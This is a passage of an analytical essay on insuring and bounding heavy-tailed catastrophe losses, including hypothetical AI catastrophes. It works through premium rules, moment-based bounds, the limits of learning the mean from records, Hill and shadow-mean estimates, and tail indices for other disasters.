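| Premium rule | Price | Finite if |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | (1 + δ) × mean | α is above 1 |
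| Variance | mean + δ × variance | α is above 2 |
| Standard deviation | mean + δ × standard deviation | α is above 2 |
| Exponential | (1/a) ln E[e^(aX)] | never |
| Esscher | E[X e^(aX)] / E[e^(aX)] | never |
| Expected shortfall | average loss in the worst 1% (say) of cases | α is above 1 |
| Wang transform | ∫ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(X > x)) + λ) dx | α is above 1 |
| Proportional hazard | ∫ P(X > x)^(1/ρ) dx | α is above ρ |

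The parameters δ, a, λ and ρ set the size of the loading, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The variance and standard-deviation rules fail throughout the disputed range, 1 < α ≤ 2. The exponential rule gives the price at which an insurer with exponential utility is indifferent about selling the cover. It fails for every power law because an exponential outgrows any power, as it did with log returns. The Esscher rule, which comes from a model of many such insurers trading with one another, also fails because its numerator and denominator are both infinite.

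Expected shortfall requires only a finite mean, but as a price it can be very high. In the running example, the worst 1% of years are exactly the years with a catastrophe, so at α = 1.5 the price would be $30 billion a year for an expected cost of $300 million. Expected shortfall makes more sense as a guide to how much capital an insurer should hold.

The last two rules in the table increase the probability that a loss reaches each thin slice of cover and then add up the slices. Wang (1996), in *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density*, favours the proportional-hazard rule, which raises each probability to the power 1/ρ. If ρ is 1, the price is the expected payment. If ρ is 1.2, a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as about 1 in 2,150.

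To see where its condition comes from, let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, so that the chance of a loss above x is p(θ/x)^α. The price of unlimited cover above K is

∫ [p(θ/x)^α]^(1/ρ) dx = p^(1/ρ) θ^(α/ρ) ∫ x^(−α/ρ) dx, from K to infinity.

The rule has replaced the tail index α with α/ρ. The integral is finite only if α/ρ is above 1, and in that case

price = ρ/(α − ρ) × K × P(X > K)^(1/ρ).

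*Statistical estimate of the proportional hazard premium of loss under random censoring* (2016) derives the same formula as an approximation for any power-law tail above a high threshold. In the running example with ρ = 1.2, unlimited cover above $100 billion costs $485 million a year at α = 1.5, nearly eight times the expected payment. At α = 1.1 the expected payment is still finite, but the price is infinite.

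An insurer could avoid this by choosing a less demanding rule, but Wang gives a reason not to. He compares a one-in-four chance of losing 4 with a Pareto-type loss that has the same mean of 1 but a tail index of 2, and therefore infinite variance. He adjusts seven rules so that each prices the first risk at 1.30. Six of them, including one based on average deviations from the median, then price the Pareto risk between 1.25 and 1.29, although most insurers would consider it more dangerous. The proportional-hazard rule prices it at 1.61. The other six cap the percentage loading for any layer, and the cap is too low for very remote layers.

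Wang later proposed the Wang transform, which largely resolves this conflict. Its percentage loading rises without limit for more remote layers, but more slowly than any power of the loss, so a finite mean is still enough. *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025) uses it to price catastrophe bonds. But there are no market prices for AI losses from which to estimate λ.

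### Pooling and the loading for correlated losses

Insurers can sometimes pool risks even when losses have infinite variance. Nendel (2026), in *Asymptotic Behaviour of Unexpected Losses and Risk Ratios for Co-Monotonic Alternatives*, studies large portfolios priced with rules that adjust probabilities, as the last two in the table do. If such a rule gives a finite price for a Pareto loss with tail index p, it gives a finite price for every loss whose p-th power has a finite average. Nendel then proves that the loading per policy shrinks towards zero in a pool whose average loss converges to the mean. For expected shortfall and the Wang transform, p only has to be slightly above 1, so the result covers losses with α = 1.5.

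But pooling lowers the price only if the policies don't all suffer losses together. Suppose an insurer prices a portfolio by its expected shortfall at 1%, and each policy's loss has a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. In a very large pool of independent policies, the price per policy is close to the mean loss. If all the losses rise and fall together, the price per policy stays at 21.5 times the mean, or 66 times if α = 1.1. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments, so a fault in one model could affect many policyholders at once.

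A proposed formula for pricing AI cover multiplies the severity of an incident by its probability and by how much the customer uses AI. It adjusts the result for the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and the risk of correlated losses, and adds a profit margin. Since there are few claims records, the probability would come partly from tests of how often a system fails in normal use. Severity would come partly from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as possible.

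This seems reasonable for leaked customer data or mistaken refunds, where insurers know roughly what similar human errors cost. The method has less evidence to draw on for a catastrophe. Testers can show that a system will carry out a dangerous instruction, but not whether the damage would be $10 billion or $10 trillion, and failing to find a dangerous behaviour doesn't prove there is none. Trout and colleagues say that the adjustment for correlated losses is the most uncertain part of the formula. If the mean severity is infinite, the formula gives no finite answer for unlimited cover.

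### A layer of $100 billion above $100 billion

Insurers usually avoid this problem by limiting what they will pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among the classical criteria for an insurable risk and treats limits on cover as part of that criterion.

Take a contract that pays the part of a catastrophe's cost between $100 billion and $200 billion. With amounts in billions of dollars, the expected annual payment at α = 1.5 is

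0.01 × ∫ (10/x)^1.5 dx, from 100 to 200

= 0.01 × 10^1.5 × 2 × (100^(−0.5) − 200^(−0.5)) = 0.0185,

or about $19 million. The table compares this layer with unlimited cover above $100 billion.

| Tail index α | Layer: expected payment | Layer: proportional-hazard price, ρ = 1.2 | Unlimited: expected payment | Unlimited: proportional-hazard price, ρ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $19 million | $77 million | $63 million | $485 million |
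| 1.1 | $53 million | $186 million | $794 million | infinite |
| 0.8 | $118 million | $362 million | infinite | infinite |

Every figure for the layer is finite, even at α = 0.8, including its prices under the variance and exponential rules. The layer pays at most $100 billion, in at most 1% of years, so its expected payment can't exceed $1 billion a year for any tail index.

A finite price can still be very sensitive to the rule's parameters. At α = 1.5, the exponential rule prices the layer at about $29 million if the insurer's risk tolerance, 1/a, is $100 billion, and at about $13 billion if 1/a is $10 billion.

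The limit caps the insurer's loss. Losses above it fall on the policyholder until the policyholder goes bankrupt, and then on the victims or a government. The expected loss above the layer is about $45 million a year at α = 1.5, $741 million at α = 1.1 (about 14 times what the layer itself covers), and infinite at α = 0.8.

Adding more layers of insurance raises the boundary, but under a heavy tail the expected loss above it falls slowly. If insurers covered everything between $100 billion and $1 trillion, 32% of the expected loss above $100 billion would remain uncovered at α = 1.5, and 79% at α = 1.1.

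## How much a known mean bounds by itself

Suppose an analyst has worked out, without a market, that AI catastrophes cost exactly $1 billion a year on average, and knows nothing else about the distribution except that losses can't be negative. This is more information than Taleb's condition provides, since a finite mean could be any number. If a government has to pay for all losses above $100 billion, its part of the $1 billion average could still be none of it or nearly all of it.

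### Markov's inequality and the two-point worst case

Write X for the loss in a year and μ for its mean. Years with a loss of at least K have probability P(X ≥ K), and the loss in each of them is at least K, so

μ ≥ K × P(X ≥ K), which gives P(X ≥ K) ≤ μ/K.

If annual losses are never negative and have mean μ, the probability of losing at least K in a year is at most μ/K, by Markov's inequality. With a mean of $1 billion, the probability of losing $100 billion or more in a year is therefore at most 1%. The mean alone cannot give a tighter bound, because losing exactly $100 billion in one year out of a hundred, and nothing in the other years, averages $1 billion a year.

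The expected excess above K is at most μ, because (X − K)+ is never larger than X. To see how close to μ it can get, suppose the loss is M with probability μ/M and zero otherwise. The mean is μ whatever M is, and for M above K

E(X − K)+ = (M − K) × μ/M = μ(1 − K/M).

Suppose the annual loss has a mean of $1 billion and is always either zero or M. The expected excess above $100 billion is then $900 million if M is $1 trillion, $990 million if M is $10 trillion, and $999 million if M is $100 trillion. Raising the threshold doesn't tighten the bound, because a large enough M still brings the expected excess close to $1 billion. At the other extreme, a loss of exactly $1 billion every year has the same mean and no excess.

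Among loss distributions with the same mean, the one most likely to produce a loss of at least $100 billion never produces a larger one, while those with the largest expected excess over $100 billion have a very small probability of reaching that amount. If the mean is fixed, evidence that huge catastrophes are rare therefore does not lower the upper limit on their expected cost.

For any single distribution with a finite mean, the expected excess over K shrinks to zero as K rises. But it can shrink arbitrarily slowly, so knowing only that the mean is finite does not bound the expected excess at any particular K.

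A ceiling H on losses barely changes the result. Because M can then be at most H, the limit becomes μ(1 − K/H), which is still $999 million for a ceiling of $100 trillion. With the $80 quadrillion ceiling, a 1 in 80 million yearly chance of human extinction would account for the whole $1 billion.

*On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) quotes critics who object that such two-point distributions are often unrealistic. That objection is fair for newspaper demand but weaker for AI, where many worried people have in mind roughly this kind of distribution, with a small chance of losing everything and modest losses otherwise.

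### What a known variance adds

Suppose the analyst also knows that the standard deviation, σ, is $3 billion. For any positive number u, a loss of at least K makes (X − μ + u)² at least (K − μ + u)². Applying Markov's inequality to the square gives

P(X ≥ K) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(K − μ + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/(K − μ), where it becomes Cantelli's inequality:

P(X ≥ K) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (K − μ)²).

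For K = $100 billion, this limit is 9/9,810, or about 0.09%, compared with 1% from the mean alone. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Verseveldt, 2024) gives the two-point distribution that reaches the limit. In this example, the loss is $909 million in most years and $100 billion in about one year out of 1,090.

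The matching bound on the excess comes from an inventory problem. A shopkeeper must order q units before knowing the demand D, and unmet demand is (D − q)+, the same form as an excess loss. Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958) finds the order that does best against the worst possible distribution when the shopkeeper knows only the mean and variance of demand. *Semi-Parametric Upper Bounds for Option Prices and Expected Payoffs* (Lo, 1987) also uses only a mean and variance to derive upper bounds on the expected payoffs of calls and puts.

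The proof is short. The positive part of any number is half the sum of the number and its absolute value, so

E(X − K)+ = ½[E|X − K| − (K − μ)].

The average of an absolute value is never more than the square root of the average square, and the average of (X − K)² is σ² + (K − μ)². Therefore

E(X − K)+ ≤ ½[√(σ² + (K − μ)²) − (K − μ)].

In the example, the limit on the expected excess falls from $1 billion to about $23 million. In the worst case, the loss is $199 billion in about one year out of 4,400 and $955 million in every other year, two values equally far from K.

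Lo's bound holds even when the share price jumps and continuous hedging fails. Lo's earlier working paper, *Semiparametric Upper Bounds for Option Prices*, specifies that the variance must be taken under the risk-neutral measure. When a trader has no option quotes, a known variance greatly narrows the range of possible prices. A trader with a full set of quotes doesn't need a variance, as Taleb points out.

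For low thresholds the Scarf-Lo formula is too loose, because its worst case includes negative losses. At K = 0 it allows an excess of $2.1 billion, more than twice the mean. Das and colleagues give Scarf's tighter version for quantities that can't be negative. In the example it applies below $5 billion, and the limit there is

μ − Kμ²/(σ² + μ²).

The improvement depends on the standard deviation being small. If it were $30 billion instead of $3 billion, the tighter version would apply at K = $100 billion, and the limit would be $889 million. A $100 trillion ceiling guarantees a finite variance, but the standard deviation could still be as high as $316 billion. Putting that into the formula gives $999 million, the same limit the ceiling gave directly. Knowing that the variance is finite is therefore no help without knowing its size, and the same is true of the mean.

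Kleer and colleagues show that even when the mean and variance are known, the average loss in years when X is at least K can be arbitrarily large for any K at or above the mean, because those years can be arbitrarily rare. Expected shortfall avoids this problem by averaging over a fixed percentage of years, such as the worst 1%. If only the mean is known, the average loss in those years is at most $100 billion. If the variance is also known, a formula in *Distributions or Quantiles?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lowers the limit to μ + σ√99, or $31 billion.

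These limits are cautious by design. In the running example with α = 2.5, where the variance is finite, the Scarf-Lo bound for losses above $100 billion is about $12 million a year, while the true expected excess is about $2 million. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) similarly shows that the loss exceeded 1% of the time can be up to 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.33 for a bell curve. A weaker assumption than finite variance is enough to control extreme tail risks, so the paper's conclusion that they become "mathematically uncontrollable" without a limit on the variance is too strong.

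### Moments between the first and the second

One way to bound the expected excess is to find a curve with a known average that never falls below the payoff (x − K)+ at any possible loss x. If only the mean is known, the curve has to be a straight line. It must start at or above zero, and its slope must be at least 1, or the payoff would eventually exceed it. The lowest such line is x itself, whose average is μ, so a straight line can't improve on the $1 billion limit. A parabola can start almost flat and still stay above the payoff at large losses, which is why knowing the variance helps so much.

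*On the Relation Between Option and Stock Prices* (Bertsimas and Popescu, 1999; journal version 2002) turned such questions into convex optimization problems, which computers can solve efficiently. The approach needs no model of how the share price moves. As Das and colleagues explain, it also handles cases with several known moments, where exact formulas become unwieldy or don't exist.

The curve doesn't have to be a parabola. Any power of x above the first will eventually outgrow x − K. Take c·x^p with p above 1, and make c as small as possible while keeping the curve above the payoff. The two then touch at x = pK/(p − 1), and averaging gives

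E(X − K)+ ≤ [(p − 1)^(p−1)/p^p] × E[X^p]/K^(p−1).

Das and colleagues credit this bound to Grundy, who derived it for options. At p = 2 the bound is E[X²]/(4K), or $25 million in the example. This is slightly above the Scarf-Lo figure because Grundy's bound doesn't use the mean.

For p between 1 and 2, the bound can hold even when the variance is infinite. A power-law loss has a finite p-th moment whenever p is below α, so every power law with a finite mean has some finite moment above the first. If the analyst knows that moment, the bound on the excess shrinks as K^(1−p). Das and colleagues considered this range because studies of sales data often find tail indices between 1 and 2, including one estimate of 1.2 for books on Amazon.

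The next table shows the lowest possible limits when the analyst knows the mean and one other moment, E[X^p]. The mean is $1 billion in every row. To make the rows comparable, (E[X^p])^(1/p) is always $3.16 billion, its value at p = 2 when the standard deviation is $3 billion.

| What the analyst knows | Limit on excess above $100 billion | Above $1 trillion | Above $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
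| Mean only | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Mean and moment of order 1.1 | $999.7 million | $997 million | $968 million |
| Mean and moment of order 1.5 | $194 million | $58 million | $18 million |
| Mean and moment of order 2 | $23 million | $2.3 million | $0.2 million |

A moment of order 1.5 gives a useful limit, but one of order 1.1 gives almost none. In the worst case for order 1.1, the whole mean comes from a $316 trillion loss that happens once every 316,000 years.

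For the running example with α = 1.5, the mean is $300 million a year and the true expected excess above $100 billion is $63 million. Grundy's formula can use a moment of any order below 1.5. Orders close to 1 give a limit near the mean, while at orders close to 1.5 the moment becomes enormous. The best order is about 1.25, which gives a limit of $181 million. This improves on $300 million even though the loss has infinite variance, but it is still almost three times the true value.

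Gao and colleagues' result for expected shortfall also covers moments of any order above 1. If the average of |X − μ|^1.5 equals ($3 billion)^1.5, the average loss in the worst 1% of years is at most $62 billion, about halfway between the limits with and without a known variance.

The mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, is finite whenever the mean is, even if the standard deviation is infinite. But knowing it doesn't give a tighter limit on the excess at higher thresholds. Kleer and colleagues show that if it equals d, the limit is d/2 at every threshold above the mean. Suppose 99 years in 100 pass without a loss. Then d is $1.98 billion and the limit is $990 million, whether the threshold K is $100 billion or $100 trillion.

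### What a power law assumes in addition

The known mean and p-th moment limit how large the expected excess over each threshold K can be. Das and colleagues prove that a single distribution has an expected excess equal to this limit at every K, and that its tail follows a power law with index p. In Grundy's version, which uses only the p-th moment, the distribution is exactly Pareto.

For Scarf's problem the index is 2, so the distribution has infinite variance, even though every distribution the shopkeeper considered has finite variance. This can happen because a different distribution is the worst case at each threshold. A shopkeeper who guards against every distribution with a given mean and variance will therefore order the same amount as one who is certain that demand follows this heavy-tailed distribution.

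The power-law pricing rule rests on the stronger assumption that losses actually follow a power law, so it gives a single figure instead of an upper limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe with α = 1.5 and a minimum cost of $33.3 billion, so that the mean is again $1 billion a year. The expected excess is $385 million above $100 billion and $122 million above $1 trillion.

Without the power law, the first of these figures doesn't determine the second, which could be anything from zero to almost $385 million.

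Knowing the tail index without the scale doesn't help either. Suppose losses follow a power law with α = 1.5 that begins at $10 trillion, and one occurs once in 30,000 years. The mean is still $1 billion and the tail index is still 1.5, but the expected excess above $100 billion is $997 million.

In Taleb and colleagues' rule, the price of the anchor option sets the scale, and the assumption that a single power law holds from the anchor's strike upward determines how option prices fall at higher strikes.

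A small departure from that assumption can greatly change the answer. For example, we can add a 1 in 80 million yearly chance of an $80 quadrillion catastrophe to the power law that starts at $33.3 billion. The probability of a loss above $1 trillion then rises by about one part in 5,000, which no record of past losses could reveal, but the expected excess above $1 trillion rises from $122 million to $1.12 billion.

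## Whether the mean can be learned

If α is above 1, the average of past losses eventually converges to the mean, but nobody can tell from the record alone whether it has come close yet.

### Why no record limits the mean from above

Suppose an analyst has a rule that turns any 50-year loss record into an upper limit on the mean annual loss, and the limit is supposed to hold 95% of the time. For 50 years without any AI losses, the rule gives a limit of $1 billion a year. If the true risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $2 trillion, the mean is $2 billion a year, but the chance of 50 years without a loss is 0.999^50, or about 95%. The rule's limit is therefore too low at least 95% of the time. A more cautious rule that gives $1 trillion a year for the same record fails in the same way if the possible loss is $2 quadrillion.

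Mixing a tiny chance of an enormous loss into any loss distribution can raise the mean as high as we like. If the chance is small enough, a record of any given length will almost certainly look the same as before. An upper limit on the mean that holds with 95% confidence for every finite-mean distribution must therefore be infinite at least 95% of the time. The general result comes from Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) contains a short proof along these lines.

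Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, point out that the result holds even if every distribution under consideration has all its moments finite. They also show how the bootstrap can fail. This popular method estimates the error of an average by drawing new samples from the observed data. If the data are all zeros, every new sample is too, so the bootstrap estimates both the mean and its error as zero.

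Lower limits on the mean are much easier to get. By Markov's inequality, the loss in any one year has at most a 5% chance of being 20 times the mean or more. So if a year chosen in advance brings a loss of $100 billion, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the mean is at least $5 billion. For longer records, Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that sharper methods are valid as long as losses can't be negative. So in the running example, the analyst could use a record of losses to show that the safety programme is worth its price, but never to show that it isn't.

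A known ceiling on losses makes an upper confidence limit on the mean possible, and Romano and Wolf construct an efficient one for data in a known range. But even the best limit is very high when the record is short. After 50 years without a loss, any valid 95% limit must be at least $5.8 trillion a year if the ceiling is $100 trillion, because a 5.8% yearly chance of a $100 trillion loss would still leave a 5% chance of 50 loss-free years. With the $80 quadrillion ceiling, the limit is at least $4.7 quadrillion a year. Even with the lower ceiling, reducing the limit to $1 billion a year would take about 300,000 years without a loss.

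### What a known moment adds

The analyst can do better if they know an upper bound on the average of the loss raised to some power greater than one. *Can we have it all?* (2025) uses restrictions of this kind to build confidence intervals for a mean that are valid for any sample size.

One suitable method, the median of means, splits the record into 24 equal blocks, averages the losses in each, and takes the median of the 24 averages. Because the moment is known, each block's average has at most a one in four chance of missing the true mean by more than some distance t. The median can miss by more than t only if at least 12 of the 24 averages do, which has a probability below 5%.

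*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys such methods. If the standard deviation of annual losses is known to be $3 billion, as in an earlier example, its formula guarantees an estimate within $1 billion of the mean after about 900 years of data. If the variance may be infinite and the analyst knows only that the average of |X − μ|^1.5 is ($3 billion)^1.5, a similar formula in *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) requires about 41,000 years for the same accuracy. With a power of 1.1 instead of 1.5, it requires about 5 quadrillion years.

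These guarantees are conservative, but no method could improve them much. Lugosi and Mendelson show with a matching lower bound that, when only the moment of order p is known, no estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(1/p − 1) as the number of observations n grows.

Another method is the truncated mean, which ignores losses above a cutoff and raises the cutoff as the record gets longer. *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (2024) finds that its error shrinks at the same rate as that of the median of means. Choosing the cutoff requires knowing the order of the moment and an upper limit on its size, which is why *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) calls the method "not entirely data-driven". An analyst can compute a median of means without these numbers, but needs them to put a limit on its error.

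Both methods also work poorly for AI catastrophes. Splitting 50 years into 24 blocks gives blocks of about two years. If catastrophes come once a century, nearly every block will have none, and the median of the block averages will be zero.

A more basic difficulty is that no record can put an upper limit on the moment of order 1.5. That moment is itself a mean, the mean of X^1.5, so the proof above applies to it too. Chen (2023) notes in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that the same reasoning covers the variance. The analyst has to get the limit from somewhere else, such as a physical ceiling or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

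### How slowly the average settles under a power law

Suppose the analyst assumes a power law with α between 1 and 2. The largest of n losses is typically about θn^(1/α), because a loss exceeds that size with probability 1/n. It therefore adds about θn^(1/α − 1) to the average. The few largest losses cause most of the error in the average, so the error shrinks at the same rate.

| Tail index α | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
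|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | n^(−0.5) | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | n^(−0.2) | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | n^(−0.09) | 2,048 times | 10^11 times |
| 1.01 | n^(−0.01) | about 10^30 times | about 10^101 times |

In the running example, recording ten catastrophes takes about 1,000 years. At α = 1.1, estimating the mean severity ten times more precisely than that record allows would take 10^14 years, thousands of times the age of the universe.

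The table may be optimistic near α = 2, since its rates apply only to very large samples. A power law with α = 2.1 has a finite variance, so the error in its sample mean eventually shrinks at the same rate as a normal distribution's, but reaching that rate can take a very large sample. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) proposes a measure of how much the average error falls as a sample of ordinary size grows, which allows comparisons between any two distributions with finite means.

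The median of means makes very large errors less likely, but it doesn't change the exponent. With a finite variance, the best general guarantee for the ordinary average is an error of at most 4.5 standard errors at 95% confidence, while the median of means has a weaker guarantee of 9.8. If the analyst accepts only a one in a million chance of a larger error, the limits are 1,000 standard errors for the ordinary average and 21 for the median of means.

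Short records also tend to underestimate the mean. In the first table of the running example, the worst 1% of catastrophes supply about 22% of the mean at α = 1.5 and 66% at α = 1.1. A record of 20 catastrophes has an 82% chance of containing none of these. Records that miss them give an average estimated severity of $24 billion at α = 1.5, where the true mean is $30 billion, and $38 billion at α = 1.1, where the true mean is $110 billion. The other 18% of records bring the overall average up to the true mean, often with estimates that are far too high.

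All of this assumes that every loss comes from the same distribution. AI systems change so fast that losses from ten years ago may be of little use in predicting next year's losses, and a longer record doesn't solve that problem.

### Estimating the tail index with the Hill estimator

An analyst who assumes a power law can estimate the mean by estimating α instead of averaging the losses. The mean is θα/(α−1), which includes the part from catastrophes larger than any on record.

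The usual tool is the Hill estimator. If X has a power-law tail above a threshold u, then

P(ln(X/u) > y) = P(X > ue^y) = e^(−αy),

so the logarithm of X/u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The estimator takes the k largest losses, divides each by the next largest loss after them, and averages the logarithms. One divided by this average is the estimate of α.

Suppose the five largest losses are $200 billion, $80 billion, $40 billion, $25 billion and $20 billion. Dividing the first four by the fifth gives 10, 4, 2 and 1.25. Their logarithms add up to 4.61, so the estimate of the tail index α is 4/4.61, or 0.87, which implies an infinite mean. If the largest loss had been $100 billion, the estimate would be 1.02, which implies a finite mean. Four losses are too few to settle the question. The standard error of the estimate is about α/√k, where k is the number of losses above the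 threshold. Distinguishing α = 1.5 from α = 1 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 35 such losses, and distinguishing 1.1 from 1 takes about 460, or 46,000 years of data at one catastrophe a century.

The estimate also depends on k. A small k gives a noisy estimate, while a large k includes losses too small to follow the power law. Statisticians often plot the estimate against k and look for a flat stretch. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) does this for the death tolls of historical epidemics. The plot may have no flat stretch, or more than one.

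A worse failure is that the estimator gives a finite α even when the losses have no power-law tail. Consider a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 2. All its moments are finite. With a very large sample, the Hill estimator would give these values:

| Losses used | Hill estimate of α |
|---|---|
| Largest 10% | 1.06 |
| Largest 5% | 1.20 |
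| Largest 1% | 1.48 |
| Largest 0.1% | 1.81 |

The estimate rises without limit as the analyst looks further into the tail, which correctly indicates that there is no power law. But an analyst with only 200 losses who uses the largest 20 would get about 1.06 and couldn't see the rest of the table. The standard error would be about 0.24, so a plot wouldn't reveal the drift either.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The previous section added a small chance of extinction to the power law, and that chance accounted for most of the expected loss above $1 trillion. Yet it would leave the Hill estimate unchanged in almost any record.

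### The shadow mean

When the estimated α is below 1, the formula for the mean gives infinity, and the average of the record is no guide either. Taleb and Cirillo propose using what they call the shadow mean. It comes from their method, described earlier, of stretching the scale of losses to remove a ceiling H. If the analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched losses above a threshold L, the mean of the original losses above L is

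shadow mean = L + (H − L) e^c c^α Γ(1 − α, c), with c = αβ/H.

β is the scale of the fitted distribution, and Γ(a, c) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(a−1)e^(−t) from c to infinity. The result is finite for any positive α.

Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. For the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than 200,000, the average was 13.9 million. They fitted the tail above that threshold, took the world's population of 7.7 billion as the ceiling, and estimated a shadow mean of 20.1 million, almost one and a half times the recorded average of 13.9 million.

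Their own estimates seem to imply a much higher figure. With ξ = 1.62 (α = 0.62) and β = 1.17 million, the formula gives about 57 million. It gives 20.1 million only with a smaller scale that already accounts for the 34.7% chance that an epidemic exceeds 200,000 deaths. That makes 20.1 million an average over all epidemics, not only the large ones. If so, the overall mean is about 20 million instead of the 7 million they report.

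Either way, the result is very sensitive to the fit. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, and moving ξ by that much in either direction, with β fixed, gives a shadow mean as low as 14 million or as high as 147 million. A 95% interval for α would run from about 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values above 1, where the mean is finite even without a ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of errors in the historical death tolls by randomly changing each one by up to 20%, and their estimate of ξ stayed above 1. This is reassuring about the historians' figures, but it doesn't reduce the error from having only 25 large epidemics.

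The shadow mean also depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling were a tenth as high, for instance because societies would always stop an epidemic before it killed more than a tenth of humanity, the shadow mean would fall from 57 million to about 23 million.

Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objects that nothing justifies the particular way Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale. Corral calculated the mean death toll above 200,000 for a pure power law with the same α and for several other ways of bending the tail down towards a ceiling of 8 billion. The results ranged from 2.6 million to 25.7 million. Cirillo and Taleb's method gave the highest, because it piles up probability just below the ceiling, which Corral considers unphysical.

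Part of that range comes from assuming that the tail starts to fall faster than a power law long before the ceiling. The lowest figure assumes that deaths become exponentially rarer on a scale of 80 million, which in effect sets a much lower ceiling. Cutting the tail off at 8 billion instead gives 17.9 million. The objection is therefore weaker if one is sure that the power law continues almost to the ceiling, but Corral points out that no record of epidemics can establish that. Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless and that people should assess the risk in other ways. That would make it harder for a government to decide how much to spend on prevention. The most common substitute, a loss that a catastrophe has only a 1% chance of exceeding, does not measure how bad the worst 1% are.

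A shadow mean for AI catastrophes would need the same two inputs, a tail fitted to large losses and a maximum possible loss. Unlike an average of recorded losses, it would at least make clear that both are assumptions.

### When the tail index is itself uncertain

Taleb (2016), in *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws*, shows that using the best estimate of α when the data leave it uncertain understates the mean. Suppose α is equally likely to be 1.5 or 1.05. The mean is 3θ in one case and 21θ in the other, so the overall mean is 12θ. At the average α, 1.275, it is only 4.6θ. The mean rises faster and faster as α falls, so guessing α too high causes a larger error than guessing it too low.

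Uncertainty about α could change a decision. In the running example, the expected cost is $464 million a year at α = 1.275, so the $500 million safety programme isn't worth buying. If α is equally likely to be 1.5 or 1.05, which average 1.275, the expected cost is $1.2 billion a year, and the programme is well worth buying.

Taleb also gives formulas for cases in which α can take any value above 1. Write a for the average α and s for its standard deviation. If α − 1 follows a gamma distribution, a common distribution for positive quantities, Taleb's formula is equivalent to

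mean = θ[1 + (a − 1)/((a − 1)² − s²)].

With a = 1.275 and s = 0.225, as in the two-value example, this is again 12θ. If α − 1 instead has a lognormal distribution, with the same a and s, the mean is 7.1θ, because values of α very close to 1 are less likely.

The gamma formula breaks down when s is at least a − 1, because the overall mean is then infinite even though α is certain to be above 1. The expected cost is also infinite for an analyst who knows only that α lies between 1 and 2 and treats every value in that range as equally likely. The mean is finite for each of those values, but the average of 1/(α − 1) over the range is infinite. Being sure that the mean is finite is therefore not enough to make the expected cost finite for someone who doesn't know α. The infinite expectation in Weitzman's theorem arises in a similar way, from averaging over an unknown standard deviation.

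A ceiling is most useful when there is any chance that α is 1 or less, because without one the overall mean is then infinite. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that α is 1.5 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.8. The mean severity is then $54 billion with a ceiling of $100 trillion and $143 billion with a ceiling of $80 quadrillion, compared with $30 billion if α is certainly 1.5. The $500 million programme is worth buying under either ceiling. It stops being worth buying if the chance that α is 0.8 falls below about 8% with the lower ceiling, or about 2% with the higher one, and it is hard to tell a 2% chance from an 8% chance using a short record.

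## Whether the mean is finite: evidence from cyber attacks, nuclear accidents and other catastrophes

The $500 million safety programme was worth buying if the chance that α is 0.8 instead of 1.5 was at least about 2% or 8%, depending on the ceiling. We have no series of AI catastrophes from which to estimate that chance, but researchers have fitted power laws to many other kinds of disaster, and a good share of their estimates of α are below 1.

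### Tail indices for other catastrophes

Chen and Wang collect estimates from dozens of studies. The table gives the main ones as they report them.

| Type of loss | Tail index α | Mean under a power law |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | finite or infinite |
| Some windstorm losses | about 0.7 | infinite |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 | infinite |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | infinite |
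| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | infinite |
| Operational losses in eight lines of banking | 0.7 to 1.2 | infinite in six of the eight |
| Marine losses of a French insurer | about 0.9 | infinite |
| Deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics | below 1 | infinite |
| Sizes of wars | 1 or below | infinite |
| Returns on financial assets | usually between 2 and 5 | finite, usually with finite variance |

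(Operational losses are those from fraud, mistakes and failed systems.)

Taleb's proof requires a finite mean. That is a safe assumption for the bottom row, which is the one that applies to option traders, but it is in doubt for most of the other rows.

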